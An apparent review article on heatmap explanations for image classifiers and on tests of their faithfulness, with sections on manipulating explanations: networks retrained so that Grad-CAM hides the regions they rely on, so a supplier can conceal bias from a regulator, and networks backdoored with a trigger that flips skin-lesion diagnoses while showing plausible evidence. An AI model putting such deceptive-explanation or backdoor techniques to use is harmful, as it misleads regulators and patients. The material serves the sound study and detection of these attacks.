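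HiResCAM avoids the strip because the gradient behind the wall is exactly zero. But the same zeros blank out everything below row 88 of the enlarged map, which is 61 per cent of the picture. The 82 rows of pixels between row 88 and the strip can influence the score through the receptive fields of the cells above, yet HiResCAM shows nothing in them. By the definition in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast scans, an explanation should identify all the regions that substantially influence the output and no others. Grad-CAM fails here because it marks the strip, which has no such influence. HiResCAM may miss regions that do, depending on how much those 82 rows matter, because its guarantee covers only the cells of the grid and not the pixels beneath them.

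Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove a theorem about a simpler network with one convolutional layer, a pooling layer that keeps local maxima, and one linear layer whose weights for the lower half of the picture are zero. All the other weights are random, with mean zero and variance τ². If the network has V filters, and V is more than 20, the expected Grad-CAM value in any cell is at least:

(V − 20)/√V × √(h′w′/16π) × τ²/(hw) × |m|

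The grid has h by w cells before pooling and h′ by w′ after it. |m| is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values under the cell. The bound is positive wherever the picture isn't black, including the half that the network can't use.

The theorem is weaker evidence against Grad-CAM than it sounds. In this untrained network, each feature map's weight is as likely to be negative as positive, so the expected value of every cell is zero before the ReLU. The average becomes positive because the ReLU sets negative values to zero. The theorem does show that Grad-CAM's formula doesn't guarantee that the unseen half will be dark, but the trained network is better evidence that this matters in practice.

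### Which networks are exposed

The obvious defence of the maps is that nobody builds a classifier that cannot use part of the image. The test pictures are also unusually well suited to exposing the error, since the unseen strip contains an animal of the same class, which activates the same channels that the network relies on above. A strip of grass would probably have produced a smaller error.

Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, found the same fault with a different construction. They arranged four pictures in a square, with the same class in the top left and bottom right, and gave each picture its own classification head that the other three could not influence. On VGG-19 and ResNet-152, Grad-CAM for the top left picture also highlighted the bottom right one. LayerCAM, which keeps a separate gradient for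 each cell, did not. They acknowledge that this could be seen as a constructed setting, so they also tried a milder version in which receptive fields could cross between pictures, with similar results.

ResNet-152 failed only because of the new heads. Each one pooled a quarter of the grid, which is equivalent to giving the rest zero weight. Taimeskhanov and colleagues justify the single linear layer in their theorem partly by saying it has been the dominant design since ResNet. But ResNet pools its feature maps before the linear layer, so it couldn't ignore half the grid as the network in the theorem does.

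This protection comes from the pooling, so it also applies when non-linear steps follow the pooling. If the score depends on a feature map only through its mean, averaging the gradients loses no information. For example, ConvNeXt rescales its pooled values before the linear layer, and Grad-CAM and HiResCAM still give identical maps.

| Network | Where Grad-CAM takes the numbers | Can averaging mislead? |
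|---|---|---|
| ResNet, DenseNet, GoogLeNet, ConvNeXt | Feature maps that enter the pooling step | No |
| The same networks | An earlier layer | Yes |
| AlexNet, VGG | Last feature maps | Yes, the dense layer has a weight for each position |
| CLIP's versions of ResNet | Last feature maps | Yes, attention replaces the average |
| Vision transformers that average their patch tokens | Tokens that enter the average | No |
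| Vision transformers that classify from a special token | Patch tokens before the last block | Yes, attention treats patches differently |

The most common convolutional classifiers therefore avoid this fault if people use Grad-CAM at the last layer. The networks at risk are mainly older ones, which remain common in medical research, and many vision transformers. Pooling doesn't prevent the fault in Score-CAM, which can brighten a region that lowered the score, even on a ResNet.

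For sensitive uses, Draelos and Carin recommend CAM on a network with a pooled linear head, or HiResCAM on any network that ends in one linear layer. Someone whose network has several dense layers can at least compute both Grad-CAM and HiResCAM from the same backward pass. If the maps differ, Grad-CAM's averaging of the gradients has changed its map.

### Scrambling the network

A heatmap could fail more crudely by hardly depending on the network. An edge detector, for example, produces an attractive outline of a bird without using any classifier. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests to detect heatmap methods with this flaw.

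One test replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working back towards the image. On Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, this took 17 stages. A variant randomised each layer on its own. If a heatmap stays the same while the network loses everything it has learned, the heatmap can't be explaining what the network learned. The other test trained small networks on shuffled labels until they had memorised more than 95 per cent of those labels. A method that explains how a network connects pictures to labels should produce a different map for such a network than for one trained on the true labels.

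Grad-CAM and plain gradients passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation failed, and so did Guided Grad-CAM, which combines it with Grad-CAM and had done slightly better in Selvaraju and colleagues' occlusion comparison.

Grad-CAM passed more clearly on some measures than on others. On Inception v3, its maps still looked much alike after randomisation according to SSIM, which compares the local brightness, contrast and structure of two images. Its SSIM scores were near the top, alongside those of the two methods that failed. Adebayo and colleagues still count Grad-CAM as sensitive to the weights. They present the tests as checks to run before using a method, not as a verdict on existing methods.

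A method can pass and still have the averaging fault. In the four-cell example, changing the head's only non-zero weight from 2 to −2 changes Grad-CAM's map from two bright corners to a blank. The map therefore depends on the network, but the original map was still wrong about the bottom right corner.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the results of these tests depend on the images used. If an image contains only one digit in the middle, a trained network and a random one may both respond to the digit, and a good heatmap would then look much the same for both. The paper introduces tasks in which the heatmaps should differ. In one, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided Backpropagation, which had failed the original test, passed this one. It highlighted both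 halves for a random network, but only the espresso for a network trained on the task. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that requiring heatmaps to differ between trained and random networks may be too weak a test to separate good methods from bad. They didn't test Grad-CAM.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to using the tests to rank explanation methods. They prove that a map of pure noise gets a nearly ideal score on SSIM, since one noise pattern doesn't resemble the next. A faithful map, however, should change only partly when the top layers are randomised. The lower layers still do not respond to smooth regions such as a lake surface, and channels with strong responses still tend to dominate the later layers. In ResNets, skip connections also carry values past the randomised layer unchanged. When they randomised one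 layer of a ResNet-34, the logits before and after were strongly correlated, so a map that changed completely would have misrepresented the network.

Their own occlusion tests reversed part of the ranking. Plain gradients did worse than Guided Backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation, which distributes the score backwards through the network. Several of the researchers had helped invent that method, so they had a stake in the outcome, but the argument about noise doesn't depend on it. They accept the test as a yes-or-no check for whether randomisation affects a map at all.

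Researchers still use the test in both ways. *AgroVisNet* (2026), which presents a classifier for plant diseases, reports that its Grad-CAM maps became nearly uniform after the head and the final stage were randomised, and treats this as support for the explanations. But randomising the final stage changes the feature maps, so even EigenCAM, which ignores the head and the class, would have produced a different map. *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (2026), an audit of heatmaps for mammograms, uses random networks only as a control, to check whether differences in the maps require learned weights. It measures faithfulness with a separate test that removes pixels.

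### Training a network to mislead

Nobody trained the networks discussed so far to produce a particular heatmap, but a seller might have a reason to do so. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, imagine a developer who discovers that an income-prediction program relies on race and, instead of fixing the program, alters the explanation before a regulator sees it.

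They showed that this is feasible for image classifiers. They trained existing networks further with an added penalty that was small only if the heatmap matched a chosen target. One target was a frame around the edge of the picture, whatever the picture showed. The table gives the share of 10,000 ImageNet pictures on which Grad-CAM's map came close enough to the frame to count as fooled, and the networks' top-1 accuracy before and after the extra training.

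| Network | Maps fooled | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 89.2% | 72.4% | 71.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 97.3% | 76.1% | 74.2% |
| DenseNet-121 | 81.8% | 74.4% | 73.7% |

Heo and colleagues chose the threshold for "fooled" by looking at examples, so the exact shares are somewhat arbitrary. They also tried the harder task of swapping the two classes' maps in pictures that contained both an elephant and a fire engine. This worked on ResNet-50 for 76 per cent of the elephant maps and 87.5 per cent of the fire engine maps, but almost never on DenseNet-121.

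Heo and colleagues tested whether the altered networks had started to use different regions. They took a DenseNet-121 that they had trained to hide its most important regions from its heatmap, and disturbed parts of the picture in the order given by different maps. The original network's map predicted the damage to the altered network's score almost exactly as well as it did for the original network, while the altered network's map did worse than a random order. The altered network was therefore still using much the same regions, but its heatmap no longer showed them.

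That result also suggests a way for a regulator to catch the fraud, though Heo and colleagues say a regulator couldn't detect the hidden bias without the original model or the training data. A regulator who can run the classifier can compare its heatmap with a random order in the same way, and a map that does worse than random should raise suspicion.

In *How to Manipulate CNNs to Make Them Lie*, Viering, Wang and colleagues (2019) changed Grad-CAM's heatmaps without retraining the network. They added one feature map to the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, filled it with a smiley face multiplied by a large constant, and gave it large weights in the head. They then lowered the head's bias to cancel exactly what the map added to the scores. Every score stayed the same apart from rounding errors, and accuracy was 71.6 per cent before and after. Grad-CAM still shows the smiley face for every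 photograph, because it multiplies the new map's large values by a large gradient.

In another version, the network gave normal maps until a certain sticker appeared in the picture, and then the map highlighted the sticker. Spot checks on ordinary photographs would not reveal the manipulation. Anyone who inspected the network's code could find the extra parts, which Viering and colleagues acknowledge as a weakness of the attack. They also say that Grad-CAM is "not 'broken'" for normally trained networks, but they worry that it relies on unstated assumptions about the network that ordinary training might violate by accident.

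HiResCAM would probably show the smiley face as well. The network adds a large amount in the shape of a face and then removes it through the bias, which neither map includes.

The ResNet-50 results are the most awkward for both sides of the dispute because the averaging fault can't explain them. A SoftCAM layer with the same weights would contain the same misleading frame. Training may have added the frame equally to the maps of all classes, which does not change the softmax output. Comparing the maps of two classes would reveal this. Alternatively, the backbone may have learned to carry evidence from the middle of the picture to cells at the edge, which the cells' wide receptive fields allow. Every number in the map would then be correct, but the bright cells would still lie over the wrong part of the photograph. Heo and colleagues didn't investigate which of these happened.

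## Whether a cell of the map stands for the patch of image beneath it

The design of a ResNet allows its backbone to carry evidence from the middle of the image to cells at the edge of the map, as may have happened in the network that Heo, Joo and Moon manipulated. The same can happen in a self-explaining classifier built on that backbone. Its logit is exactly the mean of its evidence map, but the backbone may use most of the image to compute each cell. Anyone who lays the enlarged map over the image is therefore assuming that each cell describes the patch beneath it.

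We make an extra assumption when we take each cell to stand for the patch of image beneath it. If a SoftCAM network's backbone ended by shuffling its 256 cells into a fixed random order, the mean of each map would stay the same, and so would the logits and the accuracy. The map would still add up to the prediction, but evidence from the lower left lung might light up a cell over the shoulder. No real network contains a step like this, but ordinary training wouldn't penalise one that did.

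Mucsányi and colleagues call this the "leap of trust" in their textbook. They compare classifiers with networks that learn to label every pixel, which get feedback on each position during training and so learn to make each cell mostly describe the area around it. A classifier gets feedback only on the average of its cells. Brendel and Bethge criticize CAM on similar grounds, and extend the criticism to an older network that labels single pixels, because it infers each label from the whole image.

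### How much of the picture a cell can read

A cell in BagNet-33 has a receptive field of 33 by 33 pixels. The receptive field for ResNet-50 can be calculated from its layers. Each 3 by 3 filter widens the field on each side by the distance between neighbouring cells, measured in image pixels, and this distance grows as the grid shrinks. The table shows the calculation for the version in Torchvision, the software library that Djoumessi and Berens used for SoftCAM.

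| Part of ResNet-50 | 3 by 3 filters in sequence | Pixels each filter adds to the width | Width of the receptive field afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer and pooling | – | – | 11 |
| First group of layers | 3 | 8 | 35 |
| Second group | 4 | 8, then 16 | 91 |
| Third group | 6 | 16, then 32 | 267 |
| Fourth group | 3 | 32, then 64 | 427 |

The original ResNet-50 shrinks the grid slightly earlier within each group and reaches 483 pixels. The same arithmetic gives 212 pixels for VGG-16.

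In SoftCAM's 512 by 512 pixel images, a ResNet-50 cell near the centre covers 0.4 per cent of the image, but its value can depend on about 70 per cent of it. In a 224 by 224 pixel ImageNet image, even a corner cell can depend on nine tenths of the image. By contrast, the square of image that can affect a BagNet-33 cell is almost exactly as large as the 32 by 32 pixel block that one SoftCAM cell covers.

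Djoumessi and Berens link the coarseness of SoftCAM's maps to the large receptive fields of ResNet and VGG, and suggest that future versions produce higher-resolution maps. A finer grid would make the maps less coarse, but a cell could still depend on distant pixels. For example, removing the last halving of resolution from ResNet-50 would give a map of 32 by 32 cells, each of which could still depend on a square 363 pixels wide.

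### What a cell does read

These widths are upper limits. The effective receptive field, the part of the image that noticeably influences a cell, is usually smaller because pixels near the centre have more routes to the cell. For example, if three layers each add up three neighbouring values along a single row of pixels, the final cell is a sum over seven pixels, which are counted 1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3 and 1 times. The central pixel has seven times the influence of either outermost one. In a trained network, the weights can strengthen some routes and block others, so the effective field varies from image to image and has to be measured.

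In *FAME*, Zhang and Günther (2026) estimated which pixels single cells of a 7 by 7 grid depend on. They picked a cell and changed the photograph in 500 small steps, each pushing the cell's values in all channels towards zero. They took the pixels that changed most to be the ones the cell depended on. On a photograph of a bear, some cells of a ResNet-101 depended mainly on the animal's head or ear, while others depended on the whole body and the background.

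They also tested three face recognition networks on a face in profile. In the shallowest, each cell depended on a fairly fixed local area. In the two deeper ones, the areas grew and moved, and cells in the top row of the grid depended on the middle of the face, so a heatmap could mark the forehead because of something about the nose.

Zhang and Günther conclude that enlarging a grid to the size of the image is unreliable. Their pictures do refute the strict assumption that a cell depends only on the pixels beneath it. They are weaker evidence against the looser assumption that it depends mostly on those pixels, because the results are a handful of examples with no average distances. (The face networks are also unlike ResNet-50 in that they don't pool their feature maps, and the same paper proposes a rival method of making heatmaps.)

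### Masking patches singly and together

To study locality, Brendel and Bethge asked whether distant parts of a picture affect the score independently. Suppose a bicycle photograph has a logit of 10, and masking the front wheel lowers it by 3 and masking the back wheel by 2. If the wheels contribute independently, masking both should lower the logit by 5. But if the network needs only one wheel to recognise a bicycle, masking either wheel alone would do nothing, and masking both might lower the logit by 6.

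For patches numbered i, independence means that:

logit(x) − logit(x with all patches masked) = Σᵢ [logit(x) − logit(x with patch i masked)]

In BagNet-33 the two sides are equal whenever the masked patches are more than 33 pixels apart, because the logit is an average over the squares of the image that the network processes, and no square can contain parts of two such patches.

To test other networks, Brendel and Bethge divided each picture into square patches and replaced every second patch in every second row with its average colour. This masked about a quarter of the picture and left a gap one patch wide between the masked patches. They measured how far the logit fell when all of these patches were masked at once, then added up the falls from masking them one at a time. They calculated the correlation between the two numbers and repeated the test with different patch sizes.

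VGG-16 showed few interactions between image parts more than about 30 pixels apart, although each cell's theoretical receptive field is 212 pixels wide. This is good evidence that the effective receptive field is much smaller. Deeper and more accurate networks, such as ResNets and DenseNets, showed stronger interactions.

Another experiment in the same paper supports the same conclusion for VGG-16. It used an algorithm that scrambles a picture but keeps its small-scale textures. Many of the objects became hard for people to recognise, but VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1 to 79.4 per cent. There is no equivalent figure for ResNets or DenseNets because the algorithm doesn't work with them, for reasons that researchers don't fully understand.

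The masking test is less strict than the equation. If masking everything at once always lowered the logit by exactly half the sum of the drops from separate maskings, the correlation would still be perfect. A network could also pass with its evidence in the wrong cells. The shuffled SoftCAM network would get the same result as the unshuffled one, because the test uses only the logit, not the map.

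Scoring patches independently also limits what a network can recognise, as in the example of BagNet's five unconnected wheels. A purely local model can't represent a relation between distant parts of an image. Radiologists, for example, judge whether a heart is enlarged by comparing its width with that of the chest. A square 33 pixels wide on a large X-ray doesn't contain both sides of the heart, and averaging many such squares can't recover the distance between the two sides. The model might still do well by detecting other signs that go with an enlarged heart, but it couldn't measure the heart.

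A deeper network could use evidence spread across several patches. No single patch would then contain the evidence, so a bright cell in the middle of the heart would be no more wrong than one at its edge. Some of the mismatch between cells and patches therefore comes from the network's ability to combine patches, which people want it to have.

### Prototype maps that move

Users of prototype networks such as ProtoPNet rely heavily on location, because the explanation usually includes a box around the area of the image that best matches a prototype. Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) tested whether the match depends on what is inside the box in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*.

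For each test photograph of a bird, they found the prototype with the strongest match. They enlarged its similarity map to the size of the photograph and drew the smallest box that contained the highest 10 per cent of values. Then they adjusted only the pixels outside the box, in 40 small steps, using the network's gradients to weaken the match as much as possible. If the match depended only on the pixels in the box, these changes would not weaken it.

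The table shows the results as percentages. The shift of the box is 100 per cent minus the overlap of the old and new boxes (shared area divided by combined area).

| Network | Backbone | Shift of the box | Fall in similarity | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | ResNet-34 | 24.0 | 23.7 | 76.4 | 68.2 |
| TesNet | ResNet-34 | 16.0 | 3.4 | 81.6 | 75.8 |
| ProtoPool | ResNet-34 | 31.8 | 11.2 | 80.8 | 76.0 |
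| ProtoTree | ResNet-34 | 27.7 | 6.5 | 82.5 | 70.4 |
| ProtoPNet | VGG-16 | 17.9 | 7.0 | 71.0 | 64.9 |
| TesNet | VGG-16 | 15.0 | 1.0 | 79.3 | 72.6 |
| ProtoPNet, trained for alignment | ResNet-34 | 8.5 | 1.7 | 76.5 | 74.0 |

So the boxes moved and the matches weakened in every network, although nothing inside the original boxes had changed. Both effects were smaller with VGG-16, which Sacha and colleagues attribute to its narrower receptive field. That is consistent with the theoretical receptive field of a cell in ResNet-34, which is 899 pixels wide, wider than the whole image. But the receptive field can't be the only cause, because similarity fell seven times as much for ProtoPNet as for TesNet, which had the same backbone.

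These figures are close to a worst case, because the researchers searched for the most damaging changes they could find within a set limit. A different branch or patch of sky would presumably do less damage. Even with the damaging changes, ProtoPNet's old and new boxes overlapped by 76 per cent on average, so the typical box didn't move to the other side of the picture.

The last row of the table shows that training can repair much of the damage. Sacha and colleagues passed each training image through the network twice, the second time with everything outside the most similar area masked, and penalised any difference between the two similarity maps. They also covered random rectangles in some training images with grey or noise. ProtoPNet's accuracy on unaltered photographs stayed the same, but the second pass lengthened training by about 40 per cent on average. The method doesn't work for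 every model, since ProtoPool's boxes still shifted by 30.0 per cent after the same training.

This study did not test SoftCAM. SoftCAM uses the same kind of backbone, so its cells can also respond to distant pixels. A change in one cell affects its prediction less, because it averages 256 cells, whereas a prototype's score comes from the single best match.

### Hiding the cause of a prediction

An attacker can exploit the same gap. Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, attacked PIP-Net, a prototype network, on photographs of skin lesions and X-rays of bones. They added a small pattern, called a trigger, to a corner of some training images and swapped their labels, so that a benign lesion with a trigger was labeled malignant and a malignant one benign. At the same time, they trained the network to keep its explanation of each altered image close to the original explanation.

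With a ConvNeXt backbone, the trigger changed the answer for 91.0 per cent of the skin images, while accuracy on ordinary images fell only from 87.6 to 87.5 per cent. In the successful examples, the boxes marked plausible areas of skin and left out the corner that had caused the change. A second version of the attack, which let the explanation change too, worked on 97.3 per cent of the skin images, and the network often marked convincing evidence for the wrong answer. ResNet backbones were harder to attack and usually lost more accuracy.

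PIP-Net computes its answer from the prototypes it displays, so the marked areas did produce the score. The trigger changed the values in those areas from a distance. In BagNet-33, a trigger could affect only the squares that contain part of it, so any change in the logit would have to appear on the map around the trigger. Baniecki and Biecek mention BagNet and B-cos but test neither.

Their other attack replaced the prototypes and left the locations unchanged. They took ProtoViT, a prototype network built on a vision transformer, and trained it to recognise 200 species of birds. Then they swapped each prototype for the most similar piece of a car photograph and trained the last layer further. The best version still identified 85.7 per cent of the birds correctly, compared with 87.2 per cent before, although the smallest version fell from 84.5 to 77.8. The main reason in the network's explanation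 for identifying a least auklet, a small seabird, was that the bird's eye resembled a car's headlight.

Baniecki and Biecek conclude that prototype networks are "at most explainable, but uninterpretable". The car experiment shows that a network can classify well with prototypes that make no sense to a person. But the rest of the network had learned from birds, and the car parts only had to provide usable reference points for the numbers it computed, so the experiment doesn't show that prototypes taken from birds are equally meaningless. Both attacks also require access to the training process, so they show what a dishonest supplier could do, not what happens in ordinary training.

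### How far the replies go

One reply is that convolutional features stay largely local in practice. Mucsányi and colleagues support this with translational equivariance. If the photograph moves 32 pixels to the right, the grid's contents move one cell to the right, apart from effects at the borders. Every cell's receptive field therefore has the same position relative to the cell. They acknowledge that a map can entirely miss the pixels responsible for a prediction, but consider such cases rather artificial.

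Equivariance rules out the random shuffle, but it doesn't guarantee that a cell represents the centre of its receptive field. A network in which every cell represented what lay 100 pixels to its left would also be equivariant. The masking test supports this reply better, since it showed that VGG-16 is nearly local. The reply is much less convincing for deep ResNets, and Mucsányi and colleagues doubt that it holds for vision transformers, which lack equivariance and whose attention can mix information from any two patches.

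On cross-sectional scans of the retina, SoftCAM's sparsity penalty raised precision for the top 15 patches from 0.46 to 0.86 with ResNet-50. The deletion score, where lower is better, improved from 0.84 to 0.57. Djoumessi and Berens masked the image itself in the deletion test, so the lower score suggests that the bright cells lay over pixels that mattered. But on photographs of the back of the eye, precision rose only from 0.40 to 0.52, and the deletion score hardly changed, from 0.79 to 0.78.

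The penalty does not depend on a cell's position, so it does not directly encourage the network to put evidence in the right place, and it would be exactly the same for the shuffled network as for the normal one. A sparse map can be easier to read and still be misaligned, and a single bright cell may look more precise than it is. Sacha and colleagues use a second pass that addresses location directly, and a similar penalty might work for SoftCAM.

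B-cos networks go further by avoiding the assumption that a cell stands for the patch beneath it. A pixel's contribution includes every route from that pixel to the logit, through any cell, so nobody has to enlarge a grid or guess which pixels affected a cell. This would also prevent the opposite error in HiResCAM, whose map was blank over rows of pixels that could still influence the score.

But a pixel's contribution in a B-cos network still depends on the rest of the picture. Take a single unit with B = 2, weights of 0.6 and 0.8, and two pixels with values of 3 and 4. This input points in exactly the same direction as the weights, so the output is 5, and the pixels contribute 1.8 and 3.2. Going by the map, masking the second pixel should leave 1.8, but it leaves 1.08 because the remaining input is less closely aligned with the weights. Masking the first pixel instead leaves 2.56, not 3.2.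 The drops from masking each pixel separately add up to 6.36, but masking both together lowers the output by only 5.

So a B-cos map shows exactly where each contribution comes from in the full picture, but not how the score would change if part of the picture were missing. BagNet can show that for patches more than 33 pixels apart, but in exchange it doesn't take into account how the parts of an object fit together.

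## What the tests of faithfulness show

Most tests of faithfulness mask part of an image and measure how the classifier's score changes. Their rankings of post-hoc and built-in maps differ, partly because the tests remove different amounts of the image and fill the gap differently, and partly because they compare maps from different networks.

### How the measures work

Suppose a network gives a photograph a probability of 0.9 for "train", and a heatmap ranks four patches of it in the order rails, wheels, carriage, sky. To draw a deletion curve, a researcher masks the patches one at a time in that order and records the probability after each step. If the probability goes from 0.9 to 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, the area under the curve is about 0.33. Masking in the reverse order might give 0.9, 0.9, 0.85, 0.6 and 0.1, with an area of 0.71. A smaller area is better, because the probability should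 fall early if the top patches matter most.

An insertion test starts from a blank or blurred picture and restores the patches in the map's order, so a larger area under the curve is better. In the example, the probabilities are 0.1, 0.6, 0.85, 0.9 and 0.9, which give an area of 0.71. Deleting the patches in the reverse order gave the same area because both tests use the same five pictures.

Average drop measures how much the classifier's probability for a class falls when the image is faded outside the heatmap's bright regions. The researcher rescales the map to run from 0 to 1 and multiplies each pixel of the image by the map's value at that point. If the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the drop is 33 per cent, and if it rises, the drop counts as zero. The score is the mean drop over many images, and lower is better.

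For single-patch deletion, the researcher puts each patch back before masking the next. Suppose the logit falls by 4 without the rails, 2 without the wheels, 1 without the carriage and 0 without the sky. A map that ranks the carriage above the wheels but gets the other two right has two patches out of place by one rank each. With n patches and a difference in rank of d for each, the rank correlation is:

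1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8

A reversed ranking gets −1.

Localisation scores include the pointing game, which checks whether the brightest spot lies inside the marked region, and top-k precision, which is the share of the k brightest patches that overlap it. If someone outlines the wheels and carriage, the map whose two brightest patches are on the rails and wheels has a top-two precision of 0.5.

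A good localisation score can't establish faithfulness, because the network may not use the region that people marked, as with the train and the tracks. In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) imagine a network that recognises tumours in X-rays by a small cross at the bottom of the image. A faithful map of that network would mark the cross and get a localisation score of zero.

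### SoftCAM against five post-hoc methods

Djoumessi and Berens used both kinds of measure on three medical datasets. The first contains 45,923 photographs of the retina, labelled for diabetic eye disease. The second contains cross-sectional retinal scans, some of which show drusen, small deposits under the retina. The third has 14,863 chest X-rays, with boxes around signs of pneumonia. Clinicians had marked lesions in only 65 of the retina photographs and 40 of the scans, so the localisation results for those two datasets are based on few images.

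They compared SoftCAM with Grad-CAM, LayerCAM, Score-CAM and two methods that give every pixel its own value, Guided Backpropagation and Integrated Gradients. Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a blank picture to the real one. They enlarged each map to the size of the image, cut it into squares of 33 by 33 pixels and ranked the squares by their average value. For the deletion test, they masked the top squares one by one in images that both the ordinary network and its SoftCAM version had classified correctly. The table shows the ResNet-50 results for the top 15 squares, which cover about 6 per cent of an image.

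| Map | Retina photographs, precision | Retina photographs, deletion | Retinal scans, precision | Retinal scans, deletion | Chest X-rays, precision | Chest X-rays, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score-CAM | 0.22 | 0.77 | 0.12 | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| LayerCAM | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.11 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.38 | 0.69 | 0.36 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
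| Integrated Gradients | 0.34 | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.98 |
| SoftCAM, no penalty | 0.40 | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.95 |
| SoftCAM, lasso penalty | 0.52 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.95 |

SoftCAM with the lasso penalty (sparse SoftCAM) succeeded most clearly on the retinal scans, where it led on both measures by a wide margin. On the retina photographs, sparse SoftCAM's brightest squares overlapped the marked lesions most often, but both versions of SoftCAM had worse deletion scores than every post-hoc method. Guided Backpropagation had the best deletion score there, although it failed Adebayo and colleagues' randomisation test. On the X-rays, every deletion score was between 0.95 and 0.98, so the scores hardly distinguish the maps. Pneumonia can fill much of a lung, so masking 6 per cent of the image barely affects the network's confidence.

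Djoumessi and Berens suggest that the networks may rely on signs that clinicians can't see, which would explain why the best match with the annotations didn't always come with the best deletion score. It is also possible that a network uses the marked lesions but can still recognise the disease from other lesions when a few are masked.

The ranking also depends on details of the test. On the retinal scans, SoftCAM without a penalty ties with Grad-CAM when the test uses 15 squares, but scores better with 30, at 0.61 against 0.73. With VGG-16 and 15 squares, Guided Backpropagation does best on the scans, at 0.65 against 0.66 for sparse SoftCAM. When Djoumessi and Berens trained the ResNet-50 to grade diabetic eye disease on a five-point scale instead of just detecting it, sparse SoftCAM had the best deletion score on the retina photographs, at 0.856 against 0.887 for Grad-CAM.

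The precision figures for the retinal scans look doubtful. All five post-hoc methods have the same top-15 precision with VGG-16 as with ResNet-50, to two decimal places, although their deletion scores differ between the networks. On the other two datasets, every method's precision changes with the network. Five such matches are unlikely to be chance, so one column may be a copy of the other. If so, Grad-CAM's precision of 0.15 is wrong for one of the networks. Such an error might explain the threefold gap between SoftCAM without a penalty and Grad-CAM on ResNet-50.

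### The network affects the score too

A bigger problem with all of these comparisons is that a difference in score may come from the network instead of the explanation. Djoumessi and Berens computed the post-hoc maps on ordinary networks and took the SoftCAM maps from separately trained SoftCAM networks.

Two networks with perfectly faithful maps can get very different deletion scores. If one recognises drusen from 3 squares of the scan and the other uses 30 about equally, masking the top 15 squares removes all of the first network's evidence and half of the second's. The first network gets a much lower (better) score, but its map is no more faithful. The lasso penalty pushes a network towards relying on fewer squares, so we should expect it to lower the deletion score even if the method of drawing the map stays the same.

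Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024) point out in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* that a network's confidence also affects the deletion score. Suppose a network that chooses between "healthy" and "diseased" has a gap of 4 between its logits, and masking a patch reduces the gap to 2. Its probability for "diseased" falls from 0.98 to 0.88, so it keeps 90 per cent of its confidence. Halving all the logits doesn't change the network's answers or the order in which it ranks the patches, but masking the same patch now lowers the probability from 0.88 to 0.73. The network keeps only 83 per cent of its confidence, so the identical map gets a better deletion score.

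The tests lack a control that computes the post-hoc maps on the SoftCAM network itself. The sparse ResNet-50 still has a linear head, so Grad-CAM would give almost the same map as SoftCAM and should get a deletion score close to 0.57. SoftCAM's large lead over Grad-CAM on this network therefore comes from training with the penalty.

The control would be more informative for the other methods and for VGG-16, whose head has non-linear layers. The TTE-CAM paper compared several maps on the same networks, but those were ordinary ResNets without a penalty. Masking squares in random order would also help by showing how quickly each network loses confidence regardless of the map.

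### Deleting one patch from a network that expects gaps

Deletion tests have another weakness. An ordinary network isn't trained on photographs with blank squares in them, so its score may fall because the square is unfamiliar, even if the pixels behind it didn't matter. One earlier remedy, called ROAR, removes the regions a map ranks highest and retrains the network on the altered pictures. But each heatmap method then needs its own network, which makes the methods hard to compare. The shape of a hole can also reveal the class, since removing a bird that a map outlines precisely leaves a bird-shaped hole.

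Hesse and colleagues avoided both problems. They divided each ImageNet picture into 16 patches and trained existing networks for 30 more epochs, with one randomly chosen patch blanked out in half of the pictures. Because the choice of patch doesn't depend on the class or on any map, its position reveals nothing about the class, and the same network can be used to test many methods. They then blanked out each patch of each test picture in turn and measured how far the logit fell. A method's score is the rank correlation between these 16 falls and the totals of the map's values in the same patches, averaged over all the pictures. Halving every logit would halve every fall and leave the order unchanged, so a network can't improve its score just by being less confident.

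The extra training hardly changed ResNet-50. Its accuracy rose from 76.1 to 76.9 per cent, and the probability it gave the correct class changed by 0.049 on average, compared with a difference of 0.133 between the original ResNet-50 and VGG-16. BagNet-33 changed more, gaining 4 points in accuracy. The ranking of methods stayed almost the same when the gaps were filled with random or blurred pixels instead of a constant colour, and when the training was repeated.

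Hesse and colleagues tested 23 attribution methods, meaning methods that assign importance to parts of the input, including the built-in maps of BagNet and B-cos. On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM scored 0.236, and the best post-hoc method, a version of Integrated Gradients that starts from random pixels, scored 0.255. The built-in map of a B-cos ResNet-50 scored 0.314, and that of BagNet-33 scored 0.797.

BagNet's score is the strongest result for a built-in map in any of these tests, mostly because its receptive fields are small. The test assumes that patches act independently. Hesse and colleagues accept that this simplification may not hold for a real network, but it nearly holds for BagNet. The test arguably favours BagNet for this reason, but the same property also benefits users, who can predict quite well from the map what would happen if a patch were missing.

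The contributions in a B-cos map add up exactly to the logit, but their rank correlation with the effect of removing patches is only 0.314.

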